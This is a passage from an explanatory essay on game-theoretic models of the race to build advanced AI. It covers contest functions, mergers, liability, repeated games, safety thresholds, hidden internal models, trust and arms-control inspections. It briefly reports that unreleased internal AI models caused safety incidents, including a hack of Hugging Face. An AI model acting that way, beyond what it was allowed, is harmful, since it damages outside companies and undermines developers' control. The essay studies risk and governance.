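Risk rises with the number of developers in every column, but the size of the increase depends on the contest function. When the highest score wins, risk approaches 1 as the number of developers grows. In the ratio form, it levels off at 1/(2 + L), because the gain from a little more speed also shrinks as more developers join.

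The decisiveness of the contest can matter more than the number of firms. If L is zero and efforts are raised to the power m, where a higher m makes the contest more decisive, the equilibrium is x = m(n − 1)/(n + m(n − 1)). With two firms, doubling m from 1 to 2 raises the risk from 33 to 50 per cent. If m stays at 1, adding firms cannot raise the risk above 50 per cent.

The rule that full speed means certain disaster is arbitrary, and relaxing it can make firms go faster. Suppose that full speed carries only a 40 per cent risk and lower speeds proportionally less. With L at zero, two firms then put 83 per cent of their resources into speed instead of 33 per cent, which cancels the whole safety improvement and leaves the risk unchanged at 33 per cent. If full speed carries a 20 per cent risk, firms put all their resources into speed, whether there are two of them or ten.

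### Races worth winning and races worth avoiding

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of market structure. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, which raises both total speed and the chance that AGI brings doom when it arrives.

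They also find a critical market size above which firms expect to lose rather than gain from the achievement of AGI, but race anyway. They do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The states in Tan's suicide region race for the same reason.

The worked example has a similar cutoff. Each firm's expected payoff is (1 − x)/n − Lx, which is negative when n is greater than 2 + 1/L. If each firm's loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize (L = 1), three firms break even and five expect to lose 0.14 each. A firm that dropped out while the other four carried on would expect to lose more, 0.29. With five firms, all of them expect to lose by racing once L is above one third, so this conclusion doesn't require an extreme view of the danger.

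This offers an innocent explanation for why the leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Each firm in a losing race would gain from a rule that slowed everyone, and Bueno de Mesquita says that firms need not be public-spirited to support such rules.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can lower the risk.

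An extension of the worked example shows one way this can happen. Suppose AGI arrives at a rate equal to total speed times each firm's resources, and firms discount later payoffs. The denominator of the payoff then gains a term ρ, the discount rate divided by resources per firm. An impatient firm wants to shorten a race it expects to gain from and prolong one it expects to lose from. More resources weaken both motives because they shorten the race whatever the firms choose, so firms have less reason to hurry in a small market and less reason to hold back in a crowded one.

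With L at 1, firms with very scarce resources put 25 per cent into speed, however many firms there are. As resources become abundant, that share falls to 20 per cent with two firms, stays at 25 per cent with three and rises to 29 per cent with five. In general, abundance lowers the share when the number of firms, n, is below 2 + 1/L and raises it when n is above that. A cap on computing power could therefore make a two-firm race more dangerous and a five-firm race less dangerous, though it would slow both.

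### Commitment and public entry

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some environments. UChicago News reports that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer path, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

In the worked example with two firms and no further losses, a firm that can commit does best to cut its speed from 0.33 to 0.28. Its rival then chooses 0.32, and the risk falls from 33 to 30 per cent. The firm that commits gains about 1 per cent and its rival about 9 per cent, so each would rather the other went first. A cut to 0.20 would lower the risk to 25 per cent but leave the committed firm worse off than before. A self-interested firm would therefore slow down only modestly on its own, and only if its rivals believed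 the commitment.

Rivals' responses also depend on the payoffs. In Gan's model, if one of several equal companies slows a little, the others slow too when the winner's prize is large compared with what every survivor keeps, and speed up when it is relatively small.

The case for a public developer is that a government-sponsored project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. According to UChicago News, Switzerland is advancing a similar model. The worked example gives this case less support. If a public project with its speed fixed at 0.1 joins two private firms, the added competition leads them to raise their own speed from 0.33 to 0.36, and the risk falls only from 33.3 to 32.8 per cent. If the project's speed is 0.2, the risk rises to 34 per cent. Replacing one of three private firms with the public project reduces the risk much more, from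 40 per cent to 32.8 or 34 per cent, depending on the project's speed. Whether the government buys an existing competitor or adds a new one may therefore matter more than how careful its project is.

### Do these models justify mergers?

Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

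The models support part of this. Suppose that two of three equal firms merge and keep both budgets, with L at zero. The merged firm expects to win 60 per cent of the time, so it suffers from its own risks more often, and it puts only 28 per cent of its resources into speed, while its rival puts in 38 per cent. The merger reduces the risk from 40 per cent to 32. Risk also rises with the number of companies when Gan lets each added company bring its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. If each company's own hazard is also fixed, companies may put a smaller share into research as their number grows, but total risk still rises with every addition from one company to five.

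In the worked example, going from six equal firms to five lowers the risk by only one percentage point, from 45 to 44 per cent. The large reductions come from going from three firms to two and from two to one, the mergers to which competition authorities would object most. If full speed carries a risk below 25 per cent and L is zero, even a merger that reduces three firms to two leaves the risk unchanged, because both remaining firms still race at full speed. A merger among American companies would also leave the Chinese developers in the race.

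The number of firms can also change. In the worked example, each firm's expected payoff when L is zero is 1/(2n − 1), which is 0.11 with five firms and 0.33 with two. If entering the race costs a tenth of the prize, five firms can each expect to profit from entering. Mergers that left two firms would triple the expected payoff and attract new entrants, unless the government also blocked entry.

These models include only the developers' payoffs and the chance of disaster. They leave out customers, so they omit the harm from a monopolist's high prices. They also treat a safe win by a single company as the best possible outcome. Many people would see lasting control of very powerful AI by one company, or by whoever controls that company, as a different kind of disaster. If merging two of three firms lowered the risk of an accident by eight percentage points but raised the risk of an equally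 bad abuse of power by ten, the merger would be a mistake.

The *open global investment* proposal aims to meet part of this objection by spreading ownership of AGI companies widely among investors. The discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* includes the idea of an extra 10 per cent tax on incomes or capital gains above a trillion dollars. These measures would spread wealth, but more would be needed to spread control, because small shareholders rarely run a company.

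Some critics suspect that safety arguments are meant to produce this kind of concentration, by persuading the government that only a few well-connected companies can be trusted with a dangerous product and that it should ban the rest. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without company ties are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is a good answer to the charge about motives, but it leaves open whether a policy that the companies sincerely support would also give them a monopoly.

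Other measures reduce risk by the same amount without removing competitors. A binding cap of 0.1 on every firm's speed holds the risk at 10 per cent whether there are two firms or ten. Gan notes that a common rule raises questions of competition law, but thinks the law can distinguish agreements on research pace and safety standards from agreements on prices or output.

Liability could also reduce the risk. If the firm that causes a disaster loses an amount equal to the prize, on top of the prize itself, the worked example gives x = (n − 1)/(2(2n − 1)), half the earlier figure. Five firms with this penalty carry a risk of 22 per cent, which is lower than the 33 per cent for two firms without it. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but a commenter in the open global investment discussion points out that near misses could bring enormous liability.

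In most of these models, therefore, having fewer firms reduces risk. This is a weak argument for mergers, but a better one against policies that would add developers to the race solely to increase competition.

### What a single choice cannot represent

Like the two-by-two game, the one-shot race leaves out time. Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026) point out that questions of observation and of coordination over time therefore don't arise in Armstrong and colleagues' race. They describe the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as an enriched version of the same static game.

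Models with a single prize also assume that the race has a finish line. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has none, and that racing ahead often speeds up rivals because they copy and reverse-engineer the leader's work. It adds that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. If this is right, the prize is smaller and the contest less decisive than most race models assume, which reduces the incentive to neglect safety. Gan works out the extreme case, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

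The fixed budget is an assumption too. A developer also uses computing power to serve customers, and could move some of it to safety work. In an illustrative scenario from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), safety work that draws on this computing power and is concentrated early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. Customers get less service in the meantime, and a company that fears losing them to a rival may be no more willing to reduce service than to slow development.

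## Races that unfold over time

Developers revise their speed every few months, after seeing what their rivals have released, so a developer deciding whether to slow down also has to consider how the others will respond. The expected response can make slowing down worthwhile for a developer that would race if it could choose only once.

### Restraint backed by the threat of racing

The earlier two-player game with a disaster loss of 100 is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 50 if both pace and 30 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 85 and its rival gets −15. Suppose the two sides play this game every year, and a disaster doesn't end it. Both follow a strategy called a grim trigger, pacing as long as both have always paced and racing for ever once either has raced. Compared with continuing to pace, a side that cheats gains 35 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year.

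Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a player gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. The later losses are worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds the gain of 35 from cheating when δ is above 0.64. The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. A government that values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the race will still be open, has a δ of 0.57 and will cheat.

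Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If a side can race for two years before its rival notices, δ has to be above 0.80. Punishment doesn't have to last forever. Three years of racing followed by a return to pacing deters cheating if δ is above about 0.75, but a single year is never enough, because the cheat gains 35 and then loses only 20.

The threat must also be credible, and here it is, because a side whose rival races gets 30 by racing too and −15 by pacing. When the disaster loss is above 1,000 and pacing is dominant, a threat to race is neither credible nor necessary.

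Repetition makes restraint possible, but not the only outcome. Racing every year is still an equilibrium, since neither side gains by pacing alone. If the players are patient enough, another equilibrium is a lopsided deal in which both sides pace for four years out of five and only one of them races in the fifth. The favoured side then averages 57 a year and the other 37, which is still better than 30. General results known as folk theorems show that, among sufficiently patient players, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure on its own. A repeated game can therefore show that a pacing agreement could hold, but not that one is likely.

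### Strategies with and without memory

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players respond only to the current state, so they can't use a grim trigger, which depends on the whole history of play. In the yearly game above, nothing carries over from one year to the next, so the state is always the same and a side can't treat a rival that raced last year differently from one that paced. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is for every side to race every year.

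This changes when racing has lasting effects. A developer that raced last year is now ahead, and its rival can respond to that lead without remembering how it arose. Economists first studied such leads in races for patents.

### Head starts and discouraged followers

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues), two firms pursue the same discovery, and each firm's chance of making it grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is worth enough to cover the cost of one firm's research but not both firms'. The firm that starts second therefore drops out at once, however small the other's lead, even though it might have won by luck.

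The reasoning works backwards from later in the race. If both firms stayed in, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience for research to be profitable even with a rival present. From then on, the leader would never leave, so the follower would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything on research now.

This holds only if the follower cannot overtake. If research has several stages, a follower may complete the first stage early by luck and become the favourite. It may also catch up unobserved if firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In the model with delays, each firm advances by one or two steps per period, and the faster pace costs more than twice as much. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to the cheaper pace. A firm one step behind sometimes stays in the race and sometimes drops out.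 Suppose the patent is worth 100, fast research costs 10 a period and slow research costs 4. If the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two, the leader goes slowly only 20 per cent of the time and the follower drops out 88 per cent of the time.

In later models, rivalry is fiercest when the race is close. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race. In an earlier model without technological uncertainty, Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

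These models suggest that a clear lead calms a race. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models another reason a race might slow. In the model, research takes a long time to produce results, and investors sometimes stop spending for a while because someone who invested earlier may already have succeeded without anyone knowing it yet. A lull in AI investment could have the same cause, so it would not necessarily be a sign of caution.

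Patent races leave out the shared disaster, however, which a developer can't escape by dropping out.

### A race with a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this danger through a rising safety threshold, the highest level of capability that people know how to handle. Each of the two firms has a speed from zero to one, and at full speed it gains one unit of capability a year. The threshold rises at a fixed rate g, which is less than one. The hazard begins only when the more capable firm passes the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

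If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm's profit at each moment is e^(αA₁ − βA₂). A firm advancing at full speed adds α to its own profit growth and subtracts β from its rival's, where α is larger than β. Both firms' profits therefore grow at α − β a year if both advance at full speed, and at g(α − β) if both advance exactly as fast as safety, whose rate is g.

A profit stream that grows at rate x, discounted at rate r and exposed to a constant hazard λ, is worth 1/(r − x + λ) times current annual profit. Starting level with each other at the threshold, the firms therefore expect:

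- Joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- Joint racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

If the hazard rises with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value.

They compare two sets of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms race while they are below the threshold, keep pace with the threshold once they reach it, and stop if they are moderately above it. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader knows this and chooses whether to wait.

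| Effective hazard | Markov perfect equilibria among the two profiles |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Suppose the discount rate is 0.10, net profit growth (α − β) is 0.04 and g is 0.5, with a constant hazard above the threshold. Joint pacing is worth 12.5 times current annual profit. Joint racing is worth 14.3 times current annual profit at a hazard of 1 per cent a year, 12.5 times at 2 per cent and 11.1 times at 3 per cent. Pacing is better for both firms once the hazard exceeds 2 per cent a year, which is (1 − 0.5) × 0.04. The discount rate cancels out of this comparison when the hazard is constant.

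A hazard of 2 per cent a year amounts to an 18 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. Firms accept this risk because they would lose only their own future profits. The public would also lose whatever else the disaster destroyed, so it would want pacing to begin at a much lower hazard.

Impatience matters if the danger builds up gradually. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from safety. With the same discount rate, joint pacing becomes the better choice if each year of racing adds at least 0.19 percentage points to the annual hazard. With a discount rate of 0.07, the threshold is 0.13 points, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous years at the end.

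### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

Above the lower cutoff, both firms prefer joint pacing, but racing can still be an equilibrium because slowing down alone costs a firm more than slowing down together. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, a firm that slows to the pace of safety gives up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth, but gets 3 points back if its rival slows too. The lower cutoff is the net cost of slowing together, 2 points, and the upper cutoff is the cost of slowing alone, 5 points. If the hazard is between 2 and 5 per cent a year, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race.

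For example, a firm may have just reached the threshold with a lead of one year of full-speed work. If it races on, it exposes both firms to a hazard of 3 per cent and can expect 11.1 times current profit. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the two then pace together, it can expect 11.8. If the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has given up its lead for two safe years and can expect only 10.7. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what the rival will do two years later.

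The situation is worse for tied firms. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so it stays the same if one of two tied firms slows down and the other doesn't, much as in Abraham and colleagues' model. If each firm's systems added to the hazard separately, a tied firm could reduce it a little by slowing down on its own.

Unlike in patent races, a large lead makes restraint less likely in this model. With a hazard of 3 per cent, a leader at the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is less than about 2.4 years of full-speed work. Otherwise it races for ever. The follower never drops out, because second place still earns a profit and research costs nothing in the model. The leader therefore always has a lead to protect, and a larger lead means a longer wait before joint pacing can begin.

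At a hazard of 3 per cent, tied firms that are already above the threshold will stop and wait up to 2.6 years for safety to catch up, but will keep racing if it needs longer. At 5 per cent, they will wait almost six years.

Fudenberg and Koh find that threats based on past conduct don't support pacing at lower levels of risk than Markov strategies do. As long as the hazard never rises so high that racing stops being a credible reply, a grim trigger can sustain permanent joint pacing under exactly the same condition as in the Markov version, that both firms prefer it to joint racing. In the Markov version, a firm that falls behind already responds by racing, so a grim trigger adds no harsher punishment.

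Memory does make other arrangements possible, including one more dangerous than pacing. The firms can take turns, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. When profits respond strongly enough to capability (α > r + λ), both firms prefer some version of this to pacing at the threshold, even though it exposes them to disaster. Firms that cooperate well therefore won't necessarily choose the safest option.

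### The lag between building a model and releasing it

So far, each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. In an extension, a firm's internal AI system stays hidden from the rival and earns no money until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore cheat by racing in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts to race too, the rival can no longer catch up.

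Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can hold at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing can hold only up to a maximum lag. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, that maximum is about five months at a hazard of 2.1 per cent a year and 4.8 years at 3 per cent. A lag of a few months would therefore threaten pacing only where the firms barely preferred it anyway. The result is sensitive to the strength of the rivalry, however. Raising α to 0.20 and β to 0.16 leaves net growth at 0.04 but reduces the maximum lag at 3 per cent from 4.8 years to 1.6.

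The lag may now be growing. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November article for the news site Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, and some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

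In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delaying a release for safety also hides the company's progress from its rivals for longer. To avoid this, they propose separating disclosure from release. A company could let outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow its internal progress and report on it before deployment. Rivals could then respond to secret racing almost immediately, even if the company never released the model.

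The extension also assumes that a model is harmless until the firm deploys it. Anthropic rejected this in its statement to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." As Mills notes, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Secret racing is less attractive if the danger begins inside the company, because the company bears the risk from the first day but profits only once it deploys the model. In the worked example, with a hazard of 3 per cent, racing in secret at full speed is then not worthwhile at any lag. This is reassuring only if the company recognises the danger, and its rival is exposed to a risk it can't see. The extension also leaves out the value a secret model may have without being released, for instance in speeding up the company's own research.

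Companies may also suspect each other of racing when neither is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that late detection can turn a decision to stop into a war of attrition.

### Safety progress, expectations and additional players

In this model, safety advances at a fixed rate, g, whatever the firms do. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 2 and 5 per cent to 0.8 and 2 per cent, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. But firms do much of the safety research, so their choices may affect g. If one firm's research raised the threshold for both, each would be tempted to leave the work to the other. And if researchers need stronger models to learn how to control them, pacing would slow safety down too. If g fell to 0.25, the hazard would have to exceed 3 per cent before firms preferred to pace.

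The model also doesn't determine whether firms race or pace when both are equilibria. Higher risk can remove the racing equilibrium, but where both remain, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Forecasting that outcome requires an additional theory of how firms form their expectations, or evidence about what they believe.

Adding players makes restraint harder to sustain, even when everyone can see what the others are doing. In the yearly game, suppose that six developers share the prize and that the risk when all six race is still 0.20. Each gets 17 if they all pace and −3 if they all race, while a lone racer still gets 85. Sustaining restraint now requires a discount factor above 0.77 instead of 0.64, because a developer that breaks it takes the whole prize from five others instead of one.

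A leader that slows down must also consider that any of several followers might overtake it and keep racing. A six-firm version of Fudenberg and Koh's model would have to track every firm's capability and specify how each firm's profit depends on all the others, so the original model's two cutoffs don't automatically carry over.

Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose each developer that is pacing has a 5 per cent chance every year of appearing to race. With two developers, a grim trigger would go off by mistake in about 10 per cent of years. With six, it would do so in 26 per cent, and the agreement would last less than four years on average.

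*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies this problem in general. Without noise that affects each player separately, a single public signal that somebody has cheated can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, but with such noise, the information needed for cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players. Collective punishment then works only if the players' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group, which in practice rules it out for large groups. Six developers are not a large group, but it still matters that collective punishment gets harder as the group grows, because a return to racing is a collective punishment that harms the developers that kept their promises as much as the one that didn't.

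Large groups that do cooperate tend to monitor each member and punish only the one at fault. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's maple syrup federation, which organises more than 7,000 producers and tracks their sales. If a producer breaks its rules, the federation can fine them, impound their syrup or ultimately seize their farm instead of starting a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky also find that random audits of individual members, with public results, come close to the best possible form of monitoring. Similar audits of AI developers would have to identify which company had raced, and the others would need a way to penalise it other than by racing themselves.

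## Races in which capabilities and intentions are hidden

In most of the models so far, every player knows what the others want and how capable they are. Real developers have to guess at both, and a wrong guess can start a race that none of them wanted.

### Types and beliefs

Game theorists represent private information by giving each player a type, which is everything the player knows about itself that the others don't. Each player also has beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to its rivals' possible types. A player's strategy specifies an action for each type it could be, because its rivals can't tell which type they are facing. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type's action is the best it can take, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies.

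In the stag hunt with a disaster loss of 400, pacing is the better choice only if the rival is at least 75 per cent likely to pace. Suppose each side is either worried, with a loss of 400, or unworried, with a loss of 100, and only that side knows which. An unworried side always races, so a worried side paces only if its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to be worried and it expects a worried rival to pace. If that likelihood is 70 per cent, both sides race in every equilibrium. In 49 per cent of cases both sides are worried, and they could have paced if they had known this.

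Doubt can also spread to players who need little reassurance. Suppose each side has a 30 per cent chance of being unworried, a 40 per cent chance of being one that would lose 400, and a 30 per cent chance of being one that would lose 600. A side that would lose 600 needs to be only 33 per cent confident that its rival will pace. But unworried sides race, so the chance of a pacing rival is at most 70 per cent. That is too low for a side that would lose 400, so it races too. Only sides that would lose 600 might still pace, which cuts the chance of a pacing rival to 30 per cent. This is below the 33 per cent they need, so they also race.

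If rivals decide independently, a developer with more of them needs more confidence in each one. Suppose it has five rivals, and a single rival racing is enough to defeat the purpose of its restraint. It needs a 75 per cent chance that all five will pace, so each must be about 94 per cent likely to do so (the fifth root of 0.75). If all five would follow the same law, however, 75 per cent confidence in that law is enough. A common rule can therefore help by linking the rivals' decisions, even if it carries no penalty.

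### Proving good intentions

A worried side would like its rival to know that it is worried, but an unworried side would claim the same. A costly signal solves this if only a worried side would gain from sending it. Suppose everyone knows that the rival is worried, and that it will pace if convinced and race otherwise. Convincing the rival raises a worried side's payoff from −30 to 50, a gain of 80. An unworried side would race after convincing the rival, raising its payoff from 30 to 85, a gain of 55. A public sacrifice, such as cancelling a data centre, therefore identifies the worried side if it lowers the sender's payoff by between 55 and 80, which is more than half the prize of 100.

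A side gives up less by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise, since it never incurs the penalty if it keeps the promise. Any penalty above 35 makes even an unworried side prefer to pace when its rival paces.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could use such methods to convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles. First, AI may change the gain from breaking the promise. In the example, if the prize doubles to 200, the penalty has to exceed 85 instead of 35. Second, intentions change when leaders change their minds or lose office. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an unworried government will take over, even perfect proof of the present government's intentions leaves a rival only 70 per cent confident, which is too little in the stag hunt.

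Patell and Guest think it is difficult to make a credible promise if the United States is certain to gain overwhelming power alone. They are more hopeful if adversaries doubt that this will happen, because the promise then only has to make those adversaries confident enough not to attack first.

### What happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which the team with the highest score always wins. The model has two states, and capability (from 0 to μ), safety and score work as before, but a higher score no longer guarantees victory. Each point of lead multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^m, where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a lead of a tenth of a point gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. As m grows without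 limit, the higher score always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

Making capabilities public reduces competition between states that discover a wide gap, because the laggard has little to gain by cutting safety and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. It has the opposite effect on states that discover their capabilities are close, which cut safety sharply.

The danger of a close race depends heavily on m. If two states know they are exactly equal, the model's payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. Here η is enmity, the same quantity as e in the earlier model. With enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster rises from zero when m is 2 to 26 per cent when m is 3, 63 per cent when m is 6 and 89 per cent when m is 20.

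When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, which gamble because they expect to be behind. These states respond less to a fall in decisiveness than close rivals do. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that with η at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. These values are a good test of the effect of luck because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave luck out, give a risk of 49 per cent with either public or private information.

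The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show that information can make a race more or less dangerous, although their paper is often cited for the finding that it increases the danger. For two teams with μ at 3 and enmity at 0.9, the risk is 13 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 27 per cent if both capabilities are public. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent under private information and 42 per cent under public information. The race is never more dangerous when teams don't know even their own capability than it is under private or public information. Such ignorance was plausible in AI research in 2013, but no policy could restore it for companies that test their models constantly.

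In the model so far, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level affect the risk, since a losing developer may run dangerous systems too. This creates moral hazard, which means taking less care because others bear part of the harm. Some of the benefit of a state's caution now goes to a rival whose victory it doesn't want. In the example of equal states with m at 3, giving both states' safety levels equal weight raises the risk from 26 to 59 per cent. When capabilities differ, the loser also tends to be the less capable and more reckless state, which adds to the danger.

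Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using researchers' confidence about the path ahead as a guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and secrecy and spending both rose. If AI follows this pattern, publishing information about capabilities will become more dangerous as the remaining steps become clearer.

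The paper's other historical cases are less convincing. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and built them quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Americans realized that they were a close second in the space race and sped up. In both cases, information about a rival changed how hard a state competed. But neither case shows how much safety anyone gave up, and the paper uses them as illustrations, not as a test.

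### Stopping when the rival may not stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study whether two firms will stop in time. As in their other model, the hazard depends on the leading firm. Here, however, each firm advances at full speed until it stops permanently, and the hazard disappears once both have stopped.

In an example from their other paper, a firm's progress adds 10 percentage points to its annual profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts 6. The hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop when the hazard reaches 10 per cent, after 5.8 years. They would do better to stop together at 4 per cent, after 3.5 years, because their profits grow by only 4 per cent a year when both advance. But if one firm stopped that early, its rival could continue until the hazard reached 10 per cent. The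 extra 2.3 years raise the total chance of disaster from 7 to 20 per cent.

More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find an upper and a lower bound on how far the leading firm will go:

- **Upper bound:** the level at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology froze at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.
- **Lower bound:** the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point.

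The two bounds are equal in the example because a firm's own progress always adds the same 10 points. They differ if a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more valuable.

Suppose each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. Until then, the first to stop loses ground and remains exposed to the danger. If news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If news is fast, each firm still wants the other to stop first, but the expected delay before one does is short because there is little to gain by holding out.

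With the paper's illustrative numbers, taken as annual rates, racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if news is delayed by more than 15 years on average. Slow news therefore does limited damage when firms are sure of each other's rationality, but doubt about a rival's rationality does much more.

Fudenberg and Koh model a firm's doubt about whether its rival would stop by letting each firm be either a rational type or a type that never stops. They call the second type crazy, but a firm that sincerely saw no danger would behave the same way. Trust is the probability that a rival is rational. They set the hazard at a rate of 1 a year, which is high enough that two rational firms would do best to stop immediately. Stopping together is then worth 10 times current annual profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74 times. A firm that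 stops therefore loses 0.44 times current annual profit, compared with racing, if its rival never does.

The firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Their formulas give the trust required for each:

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
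| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

With a delay of two years, the outcome depends on the level of trust. If trust is below 8.7 per cent, the firms race in every equilibrium until disaster occurs. Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, they may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17.4 per cent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is otherwise likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. At 50 per cent trust, that chance is at most 4.4 per cent.

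When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But breaking an agreement to stop together also becomes more tempting, because a firm can keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and that proof arrives sooner. In an example with a trust level of 8.3 per cent, stopping together is an equilibrium with a delay of four years, but not with a delay of two years or one, so better monitoring that cut the delay from four years to one would make a race certain. At six months, early stopping becomes possible again because a firm is willing to go first.

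The required levels of trust are low because racing would bring disaster within about a year on average. Whether each column rises or falls matters more than the levels. The results also depend on the assumption that firms cannot restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if they could, the threat to resume might sustain an earlier stop but might also sustain a race beyond the upper bound.

### Inspections that reveal too much

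States can build trust by letting rivals inspect their arms, but they often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying with an agreement, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot reach an agreement.

In their model, one state may secretly try to arm, and the other receives imperfect evidence of whether it has. The first state complies if

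δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

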